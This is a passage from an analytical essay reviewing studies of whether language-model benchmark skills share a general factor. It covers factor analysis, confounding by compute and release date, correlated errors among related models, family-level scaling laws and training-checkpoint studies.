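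This approach can compare models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models and benchmarks connect them. Ho and colleagues needed this because they had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The index gives each model one number because it assumes a single dimension, so the single number is not evidence for that assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is, strictly speaking, false. The evidence comes from how well the index's predictions match the real scores. The predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Epoch AI also found that the index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, but that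 figure is less informative because the index is built from those same benchmarks.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many benchmarks that its general index, the ECI, leaves out, so a model's ECI score omits much of the available evidence on hacking. Hacking is one of the skills that matter most for the lineage claim.

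### Four dimensions, or eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight skills, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge, and social and ethical judgment. They chose the number of factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. All eight factors reappeared with little change when they left out a random 30% of the models.

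That stability does not show that the skills are independent. Maimon and colleagues used a model that assumes uncorrelated skills, and they favour rotations that keep factors uncorrelated and tie each task to only a few of them. Ilić had pointed out in 2023 that such rotations make it mathematically impossible to find a general factor. An analyst can still extract eight separate skills from a table with one dominant dimension. The finer description may be useful, for example to someone choosing a model for legal documents, but it does not contradict the studies that found one factor.

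Zhu tested whether extra dimensions carry real information by predicting scores on one benchmark from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work (tasks that a model does over many steps, often using tools), a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods, which worked best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. So there is probably more than one dimension, but the others add little to the first.

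A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four dimensions: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. It also includes human scores. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale cannot produce both patterns. One scale therefore fits language models fairly well partly because of which test-takers are included in the data.

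The four-dimensional version predicted left-out scores better than a single index, but only 6% of the table held real scores. Repeated runs of the analysis agreed on the dimensions only with further assumptions, one of which was that each new release in a series, such as the Claude Opus models, probably improves on the one before. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in sparse data, but it partly assumes the lineage claim is true, so the resulting estimates are poor evidence for it.

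### The component that separates Claude models

In an analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham applied PCA to the scores behind the ECI. The first component explained about half of the variance, less than in most of the other studies. One likely reason is that the benchmarks were more varied, including video questions, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio. All the weights in the first component were positive, and the largest were fairly similar in size, from 0.30 for a graduate-level science test to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark.

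PCA needs a complete table, and this one had many gaps. Burnham kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, Burnham used the best one. A logit transformation then stretched differences near 0 and 100%, where a few points can reflect a large difference in ability. Burnham filled each gap by averaging the results on that benchmark from the five models with the most similar scores, giving more weight to the closest.

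This procedure, called k-nearest-neighbours imputation, assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others. That is close to the hypothesis under study, so the filled-in scores may make the table look more orderly than real scores would. They could also strengthen a pattern specific to one company, if the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models.

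The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its weights were positive for agentic benchmarks, such as simulated office work (0.42) and two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35), and negative for video questions (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest mathematics problems (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, which is why Burnham called it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, so it could equally be called a contrast between two companies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may differ.

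This component is uncorrelated with the first, so it describes strengths and weaknesses relative to a model's general level. A high score on it does not mean that Claude models were bad at mathematics or became worse at it. Ho and colleagues saw a related pattern in the errors of the index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. Both analyses draw on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

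The obvious explanation is that developers have different priorities. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and Burnham notes that its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it made no similar effort. If improving one skill raised all the others equally, a company's priorities would not create this gap between its scores. Burnham therefore counts the component as a bit of evidence for the "contingent" world, in which developers must work on each skill separately.

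Burnham also says the evidence is not very strong. The component is small, and a modest gap between skills is compatible with a good deal of transfer. Training on coding might have improved Claude's mathematics substantially, though less than direct work on mathematics improved OpenAI's models. A comparison of finished models can't show how good Claude would have been at mathematics without the coding work.

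Burnham proposes a better test, which is to check whether the general component correlates with a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for. But nobody outside the companies knows what counts as unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the selection of benchmarks.

### Tables without a history

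These studies support the population claim for the skills they cover. Researchers can rank models on roughly one scale, whether they use 29 models or several thousand. The claim has much less support for some of the skills that could give an AI system power. Neither the 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues analysed nor the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used included persuasion.

The lineage claim is about how skills change within a lineage, but these tables give each model, or each setting of a model, only one row of scores. Shuffling the rows and deleting the models' names and release dates would not change the correlations, components or percentages, because the calculations don't use information about which model came from which. For example, the table that Burnell and colleagues analysed contains two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, from January and November 2022. Their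 factor analysis treats the difference between them the same way as the difference between BLOOM and OPT, two unrelated models from different organisations.

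## Shared recipes, shared ancestry and release dates as common causes

Developers train most language models on similar text with similar methods, and often build them from one another's models. Each of these practices can create a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither affects the other. Coding and persuasion scores could therefore correlate across a leaderboard even if training in one skill never improved the other. A thousand models with shared ancestry also provide much less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

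### How each common cause links skills

A common cause can make skills correlate across models only if the models received different amounts of it. Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, varies widely. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more text, which improves the model's predictions of everything in that text, including legal contracts and program code. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and found that pretraining compute and whether a model had been fine-tuned together accounted for 57% of the variation.

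Developers also draw on overlapping collections of web pages, and a larger collection usually contains more chemistry, more law and more history. Jin and colleagues say this is probably why scores on most of MMLU's 57 exam subjects are highly correlated, even for subjects that seem unrelated.

Post-training recipes spread because developers copy what works. A published recipe may include separate exercises for mathematics, coding and following instructions. Models trained with it will beat other models in all three, even if each set of exercises improves only its own subject. Distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a stronger "teacher" model, has a similar effect. If the answers cover many subjects, models trained by a good teacher will outscore models trained by a poor one in many of them.

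Fine-tuned models also inherit much of their pattern of strengths from the base model. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied 2,934 public models, many of them fine-tuned from other models or made by merging several. They predicted which test questions each model would answer correctly. When they assumed that a model is similar to the models it was made from, the correlation between predicted and actual performance rose by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

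Preparation for benchmarks can also be a common cause. A company that prepares thoroughly for the best-known tests will do better on all of them than one that ignores them. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed correcting for release date because later models are more likely to have been trained on the kinds of task in the tests.

Release date is a proxy for other causes, since developers have used more compute and data, better recipes and more benchmark preparation over time. Later models are therefore stronger than early ones at most skills, whether or not those skills are related.

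### Removing the effect of release date

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025 and measured how much of the general factor is due to release date. The main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

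For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores against release date. The line rose by 9 points a year for MMLU and by 34 for MATH. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores, with the other three benchmarks in between. If date were the only link between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, their correlation would be the product of their separate correlations with date, √0.47 × √0.72, or about 0.58. So two benchmarks can correlate fairly strongly just because newer models score higher on both.

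Krakauer then subtracted the lines, leaving only how far each model was above or below the usual score for its date. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. With five benchmarks, that corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.87 to 0.71. (Krakauer gives the starting average as 0.82, but that is too low for a 90% share when all five benchmarks have nearly equal weights.)

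With the date trend subtracted, GSM8K scores correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval scores but at only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond scores. Subtracting the trend does not remove other common causes. Companies release large and small models in the same month, for example, so differences in compute could still produce much of the remaining correlation.

Krakauer also split the models into four release periods and analysed each period separately. This analysis used four benchmarks and left out GPQA Diamond because fewer models had scores for it.

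| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models became more specialised when developers began training them to reason at length. That may be right, but the last period has only four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, and the first component would typically explain more than half of the variance even if the scores were random. The 80% figure for mid-2024 is somewhat better evidence that skills correlate among models of similar age, though it comes from only seven models.

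### Why 1,500 models can be worth about 12

Larger tables may not fully solve the problem of small samples, because many of their models are closely related. Of the 4,576 models on the version of the Open LLM Leaderboard that Jin and colleagues used, 796 came from the Qwen2.5 family, and 332 of those were versions of a single base model, Qwen2.5-14B.

A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of how much information relatives add. Suppose a table has n models in equal families of m. Two models from the same family have scores that correlate at ρ, and models from different families are independent. If each score has variance σ², the sum of one family's scores has variance

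mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

The first part is the variance of the m scores, and the second is the covariance between every pair of them, counted in both orders. The average score of all n models then has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For independent models it would be σ²/n, so the table gives the average score as precisely as this number of independent models would:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,500 models in ten families of 150 and a within-family correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 120.2, so the models carry about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones. Adding more fine-tuned versions would hardly help, because ten families with this correlation can never carry more information than 10/0.8, or 12.5, independent models. Adding an eleventh family would help more than adding another thousand models to the first ten.

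The formula is for a mean. It is only a guide for correlations, because their precision depends on how strongly both skills cluster within families. If two skills are unrelated, for example, the product of their within-family correlations replaces ρ. If that correlation is 0.8 for each skill, the product is 0.64, and the table gives about as much information as 16 independent models.

Either way, the estimate becomes much less precise. A correlation of 0.7 among 1,500 independent models would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.72. With 12 or 13 models, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. Including related models makes an estimate less certain without necessarily shifting it, which fits Ilić and Gignac's finding that stricter filtering of near-copies hardly changed their general factor.

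Researchers can account for related observations by treating them as a group when they estimate uncertainty. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models two at a time, which gives 703 pairs. Each model appears in 37 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Tieman and Markou therefore drew random samples of models rather than pairs to estimate how much their results might vary by chance. Sampling whole model families would account for shared ancestry in the same way.

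### Models that fail on the same questions

Models' mistakes are also evidence that they are not independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Applied to the nine models as if they were one family, the formula above gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes.

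This calculation assumes every pair of models has the same correlation, but the actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method that doesn't make this assumption also gave 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, but a vote among independent models with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

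Shared errors, where two models fail on the same questions, are a sign of common causes, but they don't show that skills are correlated, for example that a model good at coding is also good at persuasion. They tend to be more frequent among models from the same family. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 openly available models from five families and found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them.

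In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choices. Coming from the same company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and having the same architecture with about 8 points more.

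Family names do not always show which models are related. In a second set of models, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two. If the two are connected, a researcher who grouped models by developer would wrongly count them as independent observations.

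More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors similarly became more alike as capability rose, and that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Copied post-training recipes could explain that difference, though the study did not test this. If the trend continues, each new frontier model will add less independent evidence than the last.

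*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found some of the highest correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. But these figures need careful interpretation because the paper measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

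### Comparing models with the same base model

Jin and colleagues tried to remove many common causes at once by comparing models fine-tuned from the same base model. All fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B had the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining compute or web data cannot explain why some of them score higher than others.

The study covers more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, scored on six benchmarks. How scores varied together depended on the base model. Scores for versions of five popular base models varied along nearly the same three dimensions, but scores for versions of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B varied along different ones. Analyzing the whole leaderboard at once hides these differences.

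Jin and colleagues then looked for causal links between capabilities, using versions of four base models: Llama-3-8B, its successor Llama-3.1-8B, and the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They assumed that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of three hidden capabilities, and that a benchmark's weights are the same for all four base models. They also assumed a fixed order in which earlier capabilities can affect later ones but not the reverse, though the strength of these effects can differ between base models. Finally, they assumed that each capability has its own source of variation, nearly independent of the other two sources.

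The last assumption is doubtful for real fine-tuning. A recipe with separate exercises for mathematics and for following instructions improves both skills directly, so the two sources of variation would not be independent. The fitted model departed only slightly from independence, but a good fit cannot prove that the causal order is right. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that two capabilities could correlate without either affecting the other, a case their method does not allow for.

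The analysis produced a three-step structure in which general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics. A one-point increase in the instruction-following factor adds about 0.3 points to mathematics for the two Llama base models and 0.5 to 0.6 points for the two Qwen base models.

The first step did not hold when Jin and colleagues added versions of two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The first factor no longer represented general reasoning and became a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills, although the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. The change in the first factor matters more for the lineage claim than the surviving link, because general reasoning is the part of the structure that resembles a general ability. Strangely, the method also placed MMLU's college mathematics before its elementary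 mathematics in the causal order.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether training a model to follow instructions also improves its mathematics, as it should if the structure is right. They fine-tuned four base models on about 500 instruction-following examples with answers written by GPT-4. The table gives the percentage scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Base model | Instruction following | Mathematics |
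|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 |

Mathematics improved in the two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma. Of the latter two, only Llama-3-8B was among the four base models in the causal analysis. If instruction following had an effect of about 0.3 on mathematics, Llama's 38-point gain in instruction following should have raised its mathematics score by roughly ten points, but the score did not change.

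Even the Qwen gains may not reflect better mathematical reasoning. Jin and colleagues point out that the mathematics test requires answers in a particular format, so a model can score higher just by following instructions better. Still, the experiment compares a model with itself before and after a known change, so it is more direct evidence about transfer than any correlation on the leaderboard.

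### When adjustment removes the effect itself

Adjusting for common causes can also go too far. Suppose more compute raises one general ability, which then improves every skill. The causal version of the lineage claim would then be true. But comparing only models with equal compute would remove most of the differences in general ability. A researcher who did this might find almost no correlation between skills and, because of this over-adjustment, wrongly conclude that there is no general ability.

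Suppose that coding and persuasion each correlate at 0.9 with compute and have no other link. They would then correlate at 0.81 across all models and at zero among models with equal compute. Compute might have raised a general ability that both skills depend on, or it might have allowed training on more text about programming and, separately, more persuasive writing. Under either explanation, the correlation would be 0.81 before adjusting for compute and zero after.

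Jin and colleagues' results make this a serious objection. Their general factor was closely related to scores on BIG-Bench Hard, which depended heavily on pretraining compute. When they fine-tuned models directly on BIG-Bench Hard, scores barely improved. If general ability comes mostly from pretraining, comparing versions of one base model removes most of the variation in it. A weak general factor among those versions would then be weak evidence about what a larger pretraining run would do.

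Whether to adjust for compute depends on what the developer plans to change. A researcher predicting the effect of training a larger model on more text should not adjust for compute, because compute is what will change. To predict whether training an existing model on coding will improve its persuasion, the researcher should adjust, since otherwise the effect of compute could look like transfer from coding to persuasion.

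Release date is harder to deal with because it reflects both compute, which might raise scores through a general ability, and preparation for particular benchmarks, which could raise them without one. The fall from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's analysis could come partly from removing a confounder and partly from removing a real effect, but release dates alone are not enough to tell how much comes from each.

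### What the remaining correlation compares

After adjusting for release date, the average correlation is about 0.71, which is still high even allowing for the small number of models. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tends to be unusually good at programming. But this doesn't show that the two skills improve together from one version of a model to the next.

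Suppose two companies each release a model every year. One company's models are always ten points above the trend in both coding and persuasion, and the other's are always ten points below it. After the adjustment for release date, the two skills correlate perfectly across the models. Neither company's position relative to the trend changes, so the correlation comes entirely from a lasting difference between the companies, such as budget size. Giving each company its own baseline would remove that difference and leave no variation to correlate.

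Comparing versions of one base model removes lasting differences in pretraining, but the versions are siblings rather than successive stages of one model. Different people made them, with different data and different amounts of care, and some versions on the leaderboard scored worse than their base model. Poor fine-tuning can damage many skills at once, which would make skills correlate among siblings even if successful training never improved them together.

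Jin and colleagues repeated their analysis without the fine-tuned versions that scored lower on average than their base model. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, then varied much less, and the causal model fitted less well. Part of the original pattern therefore depended on models that fine-tuning had made worse, while the lineage claim is about what happens when a developer improves a model.

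## Studies that follow model families across size and training time

A model family's trajectory can mean a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained the same way, the checkpoints of a single training run, or a company's successive releases. The factors that vary are different in each series.

Models in a size series differ mainly in their number of parameters. The large model does not start from the small one's parameters, so the series is not a lineage by descent. Checkpoints are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Later checkpoints have been trained on more text, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the type of data may also have changed. Between releases, everything can change at once. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that its openly documented 8-billion-parameter model beat the previous release on all but two of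 the reported benchmarks, but we can't tell from those scores which change was responsible.

### One recipe at two sizes

The two sizes of Olmo 3 Base had the same pretraining data mix (76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% program code), but they differed in more than size. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion, and the larger model had twice the peak learning rate. The table gives average scores for each group of benchmarks and includes the previous generation, OLMo 2, for comparison.

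| Benchmarks | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| Code | 10.4 | 20.5 | 30.7 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.6 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
| Multiple choice, other | 75.2 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 85.6 |
| Written answers | 72.4 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 79.8 |

The larger Olmo 3 model did better on all 39 benchmarks. The gains ranged from 0.6 points on a set of hard programming problems, which both models nearly always failed, to 19.9 points on a multiple-choice reading test. The team did not run four of the benchmarks before release, so tuning to the tests cannot explain the gains on those four.

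This is good evidence that the skills in the table improve together as models get larger. It does not show that a single ability produced the gains, because a larger model can learn more from every part of a broad mix of training data. None of the 39 benchmarks measures hacking or persuasion.

### Sloth: separate starting levels, shared slopes

Two sizes from one developer give little information about other families. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, combined 30 families in one scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from a model's size and the amount of text in its training. They assumed that a few hidden skills determine the scores on all benchmarks. For family i, the level of skill k is

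θᵢₖ = αᵢₖ + βₖ₁ log s + βₖ₂ log t + βₖ₃ (log s × log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The last term allows extra size to help more, or less, when there is more text. To predict a benchmark score, the method takes a weighted sum of the skills, adds a constant for the benchmark, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing.

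The starting level, α, has a separate value for each family and skill. The slopes, β, differ between skills but are the same for every family. Because α absorbs lasting differences between developers, such as better data, the slopes come mainly from comparing models within a family. This makes them more relevant to the lineage claim than any correlation across a leaderboard.

But sharing the slopes across families assumes part of the lineage claim instead of testing it. The formula lets skills grow at different rates, and even lets a skill decline with size, but each skill must have the same slope in every family. Suppose that each tenfold increase in size raises persuasion by 10 points in two families and lowers it by 5 points in a third. If each family has the same number of models at the same sizes, the best-fitting shared slope is a gain of 5 points. The formula would then predict that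 persuasion rises in all three families, and its slopes would not show the decline in the third.

Maia Polo and colleagues made this choice for a practical reason. Earlier work by Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own slopes, often fitted to three to five models. Sloth needs only one model from a new family because it estimates the slopes from the other families.

To test the method, Maia Polo and colleagues hid all but the smallest model of a family and predicted the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that treated every benchmark as a separate skill. In another test they revealed the two smallest models, so that a rival formula could fit slopes specific to that family, and Sloth again compared well with it. These results support using shared slopes for forecasting, but they are weaker evidence that the true slopes are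 equal. A slope fitted to only two models is so noisy that the average slope across many families can predict better, even if it is wrong for that family.

The Olmo scores above allow a rough check of whether model families share a slope. Moving from 7 to 32 billion parameters added 10.1 points in code for OLMo 2 and 9.0 for Olmo 3, which looks like a shared slope with different starting levels. However, Sloth's slopes apply before an S-shaped curve produces the scores, and on that earlier scale a gain from 10% to 20% is larger than a gain from 31% to 40%. With a standard logistic curve, OLMo 2 gained 0.80 units in code and 0.49 in mathematics, while Olmo 3 gained 0.40 and 0.30. Differences in training length between the sizes may explain some of this gap, but whether two families have equal slopes evidently depends on the scale used.

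The slopes also differed between skills. In a version with three skills, Maia Polo and colleagues found that "reasoning" depended mostly on model size, while "knowledge" depended strongly on both size and training text. "Instruction following" varied much more with instruction tuning than with size or training text. They named each skill based on the benchmarks that weighed most on it, and the interpretation of instruction following did not hold in versions with two or four skills.

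Sloth treats a base model and its instruction-tuned version as different families because instruction tuning can change a model so much. Any effect of post-training therefore shows up in the starting levels. The slopes describe what happens when a developer uses more parameters or more text, and they don't measure the effect of post-training methods such as reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

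### Four skills with margins of error

Several of the same researchers extended the approach in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 285 models from 170 families on the same 12 benchmarks. They settled on four skills because a standard criterion that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters improved sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four. They tied each skill to one benchmark to make its meaning clear. The table gives the estimated slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

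| Skill | Slope for model size | Slope for training text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) |
| Instruction following | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) |
| Common sense | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) |

All eight slopes are at least 2.8 standard errors above zero, so on average all four skills improve with both size and text. But they improve at very different rates. The slope for model size is more than four times as steep for common sense as for instruction following.

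Unequal slopes also mean that two models with the same training compute can have different strengths. With a budget of about 2.5 × 10²³ calculations, the fitted formula predicts that the best model for mathematics has 2.8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, while the best for common sense has 180 billion parameters and 0.24 trillion tokens. Cai and colleagues limited the search to 15 trillion tokens and 180 billion parameters, and each result lies at one of these limits. The exact numbers therefore matter less than the overall pattern of more data for mathematics and more parameters for common sense.

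To test their predictions, Cai and colleagues withheld models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B and calculated a 95% prediction interval for each score. Nearly all the intervals contained the real score. The intervals were wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, because scores on those two benchmarks did not rise consistently with the number of parameters. Success on these benchmarks is less impressive because a wide interval is more likely to contain the real score.

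These slopes reflect change within families less purely than Sloth's do. The 285 models come from 170 families, so the average family has fewer than two models, and a single model cannot show how skills change with size. Cai and colleagues treat the families' starting levels as random draws from one distribution, unrelated to size or training text. This lets single-model families influence the slopes, but only through comparisons with other families. If companies with large models also tend to have better data, the slope for size could include some of that advantage.

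The framework still assumes that every model family has the same slopes. Cai and colleagues leave slopes that differ between families to future work, and suggest that base models and their post-trained versions may benefit differently from extra parameters or training text. So neither study tested whether skills rise in the same proportions in every family.

### Separating model size from measurement error

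Kearns approached the same problem through factor analysis, using a "structured capabilities" model that accounts for both the size of the AI models and measurement error in each test. Each capability depends on the logarithm of an AI model's size, and each test score is a weighted sum of capabilities plus an error specific to that test. Ordinary factor analysis allows for these errors but ignores size, while methods that combine PCA with scaling laws include size but not the errors.

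In Kearns's leaderboard data, model size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in each task. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. One dominant factor had explained 72% of the shared variance, but when the analysis included size, there were three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns took this as confirmation that the dominant factor was only a stand-in for size.

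However, Kearns not only added size in that comparison but also rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with capability. When Kearns fitted a model to the rescaled scores without size, its three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The three factors still correlated with size.

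Kearns then estimated capabilities from 18 tasks and used them to predict scores on the remaining one, using the weaker 80% of models to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the PCA method and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average advantage came from a single task about the order of events.

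Unlike Sloth, the structured model has no term for a model's family, so its estimate of the effect of size mixes differences between companies with differences among one company's models. It may describe the leaderboard better than earlier factor models did, but it provides little evidence about any particular family.

### Skills that appear early, late or never

Checkpoints allow a more direct test of the lineage claim because they follow one model through training. Pythia, which Stella Biderman and colleagues released in 2023, was an early suite of models with public checkpoints. Newer projects also publish them, some at very short intervals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 7B has a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, while Apertus 8B has one about every 210 billion.

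*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in the open models Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Amber and Crystal. It used about 20 checkpoints per model, taken within the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded when each task first passed a fixed level of accuracy. The models learned early to copy text and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in simple cases. They then learned to change letters to capitals, to change word forms (such as "run" to "running"), and to translate, in that order. Harder tasks came last, and accuracy stayed near zero throughout on most tasks that combined reversing a word with another step.

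Models learned the tasks in a similar order. When a task counted as learned at 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, which was trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, which was trained mainly on code. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so tasks that were too hard for every model made the orders look more alike. The agreement also fell substantially when they instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

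Skills that emerge in a shared order improve at different times. A model may already copy text almost perfectly when its translation has barely begun to improve. In 54 of 76 cases, tasks that combined two steps emerged no earlier than the steps did. So a skill that depends on several others can stay flat through much of training and rise later, and a test of whether skills improve together over a short part of training could miss the connection.

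Liu and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on different tasks and found that tasks with similar activity tended to improve along similar curves. They could predict the curve of a combined task they had left out from this similarity alone, accounting for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This result fits Thomson's idea of overlapping processes, although the study did not train any of those processes separately.

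More demanding skills can depend heavily on the stage of training. *How2Everything* (2026) reports OLMo 2 7B's scores on How2Bench, a test based on how-to procedures from the web. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that this model's pretraining ended at 3,896 billion tokens, so the training steps can be converted into approximate amounts of text.

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Approximate tokens | How2Bench score |
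|---|---|---|
| Step 9,000 | 38 billion | 0.1 |
| Step 46,000 | 190 billion | 2.6 |
| Step 187,000 | 780 billion | 7.1 |
| Step 743,000 | 3.1 trillion | 8.8 |
| Step 928,646 (end of pretraining) | 3.9 trillion | 10.4 |
| After mid-training | About 50 billion more | 22.3 |
| After post-training | | 27.4 |

Between steps 187,000 and 743,000, the total amount of training text quadrupled, but the model's score rose by less than 2 points. Mid-training, the short stage on selected data that follows pretraining, added about 12 points with just over 1% more text. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored only 1.6 at the end of pretraining and 6.4 after mid-training. Post-training then raised the larger model's score by 5 points but lowered the smaller model's slightly, to 6.0.

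The selected data may not account for the whole jump. Ettinger and colleagues warn that scores in the middle of pretraining depend strongly on the learning rate, which is still high at that point. A researcher can get a fair score for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by lowering the learning rate to zero in a side run before testing. This took too much compute for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the team tested an average of four neighbouring checkpoints. Because of the high learning rate, testing a raw checkpoint can underestimate what a model has learned, and the end of a stage can look like a sudden gain in many skills at once.

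### When the data mix changes

Comparisons across model sizes and pretraining checkpoints usually keep the data mix fixed or nearly fixed. They provide evidence that most of the skills a broad mix covers tend to improve together as models get larger or train on more text. They cannot show whether a different mix would produce the same pattern, and developers create the mix partly through separate work on each skill. For mid-training alone, the Olmo 3 team considered 25 sources of mathematics data and tested them in 80 short training runs.

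Ettinger and colleagues also ran mid-training with deliberately unbalanced mixes of 100 billion tokens each. One left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and another left out question answering and general instructions. The table compares these mixes with the final mix, which included all these types of data.

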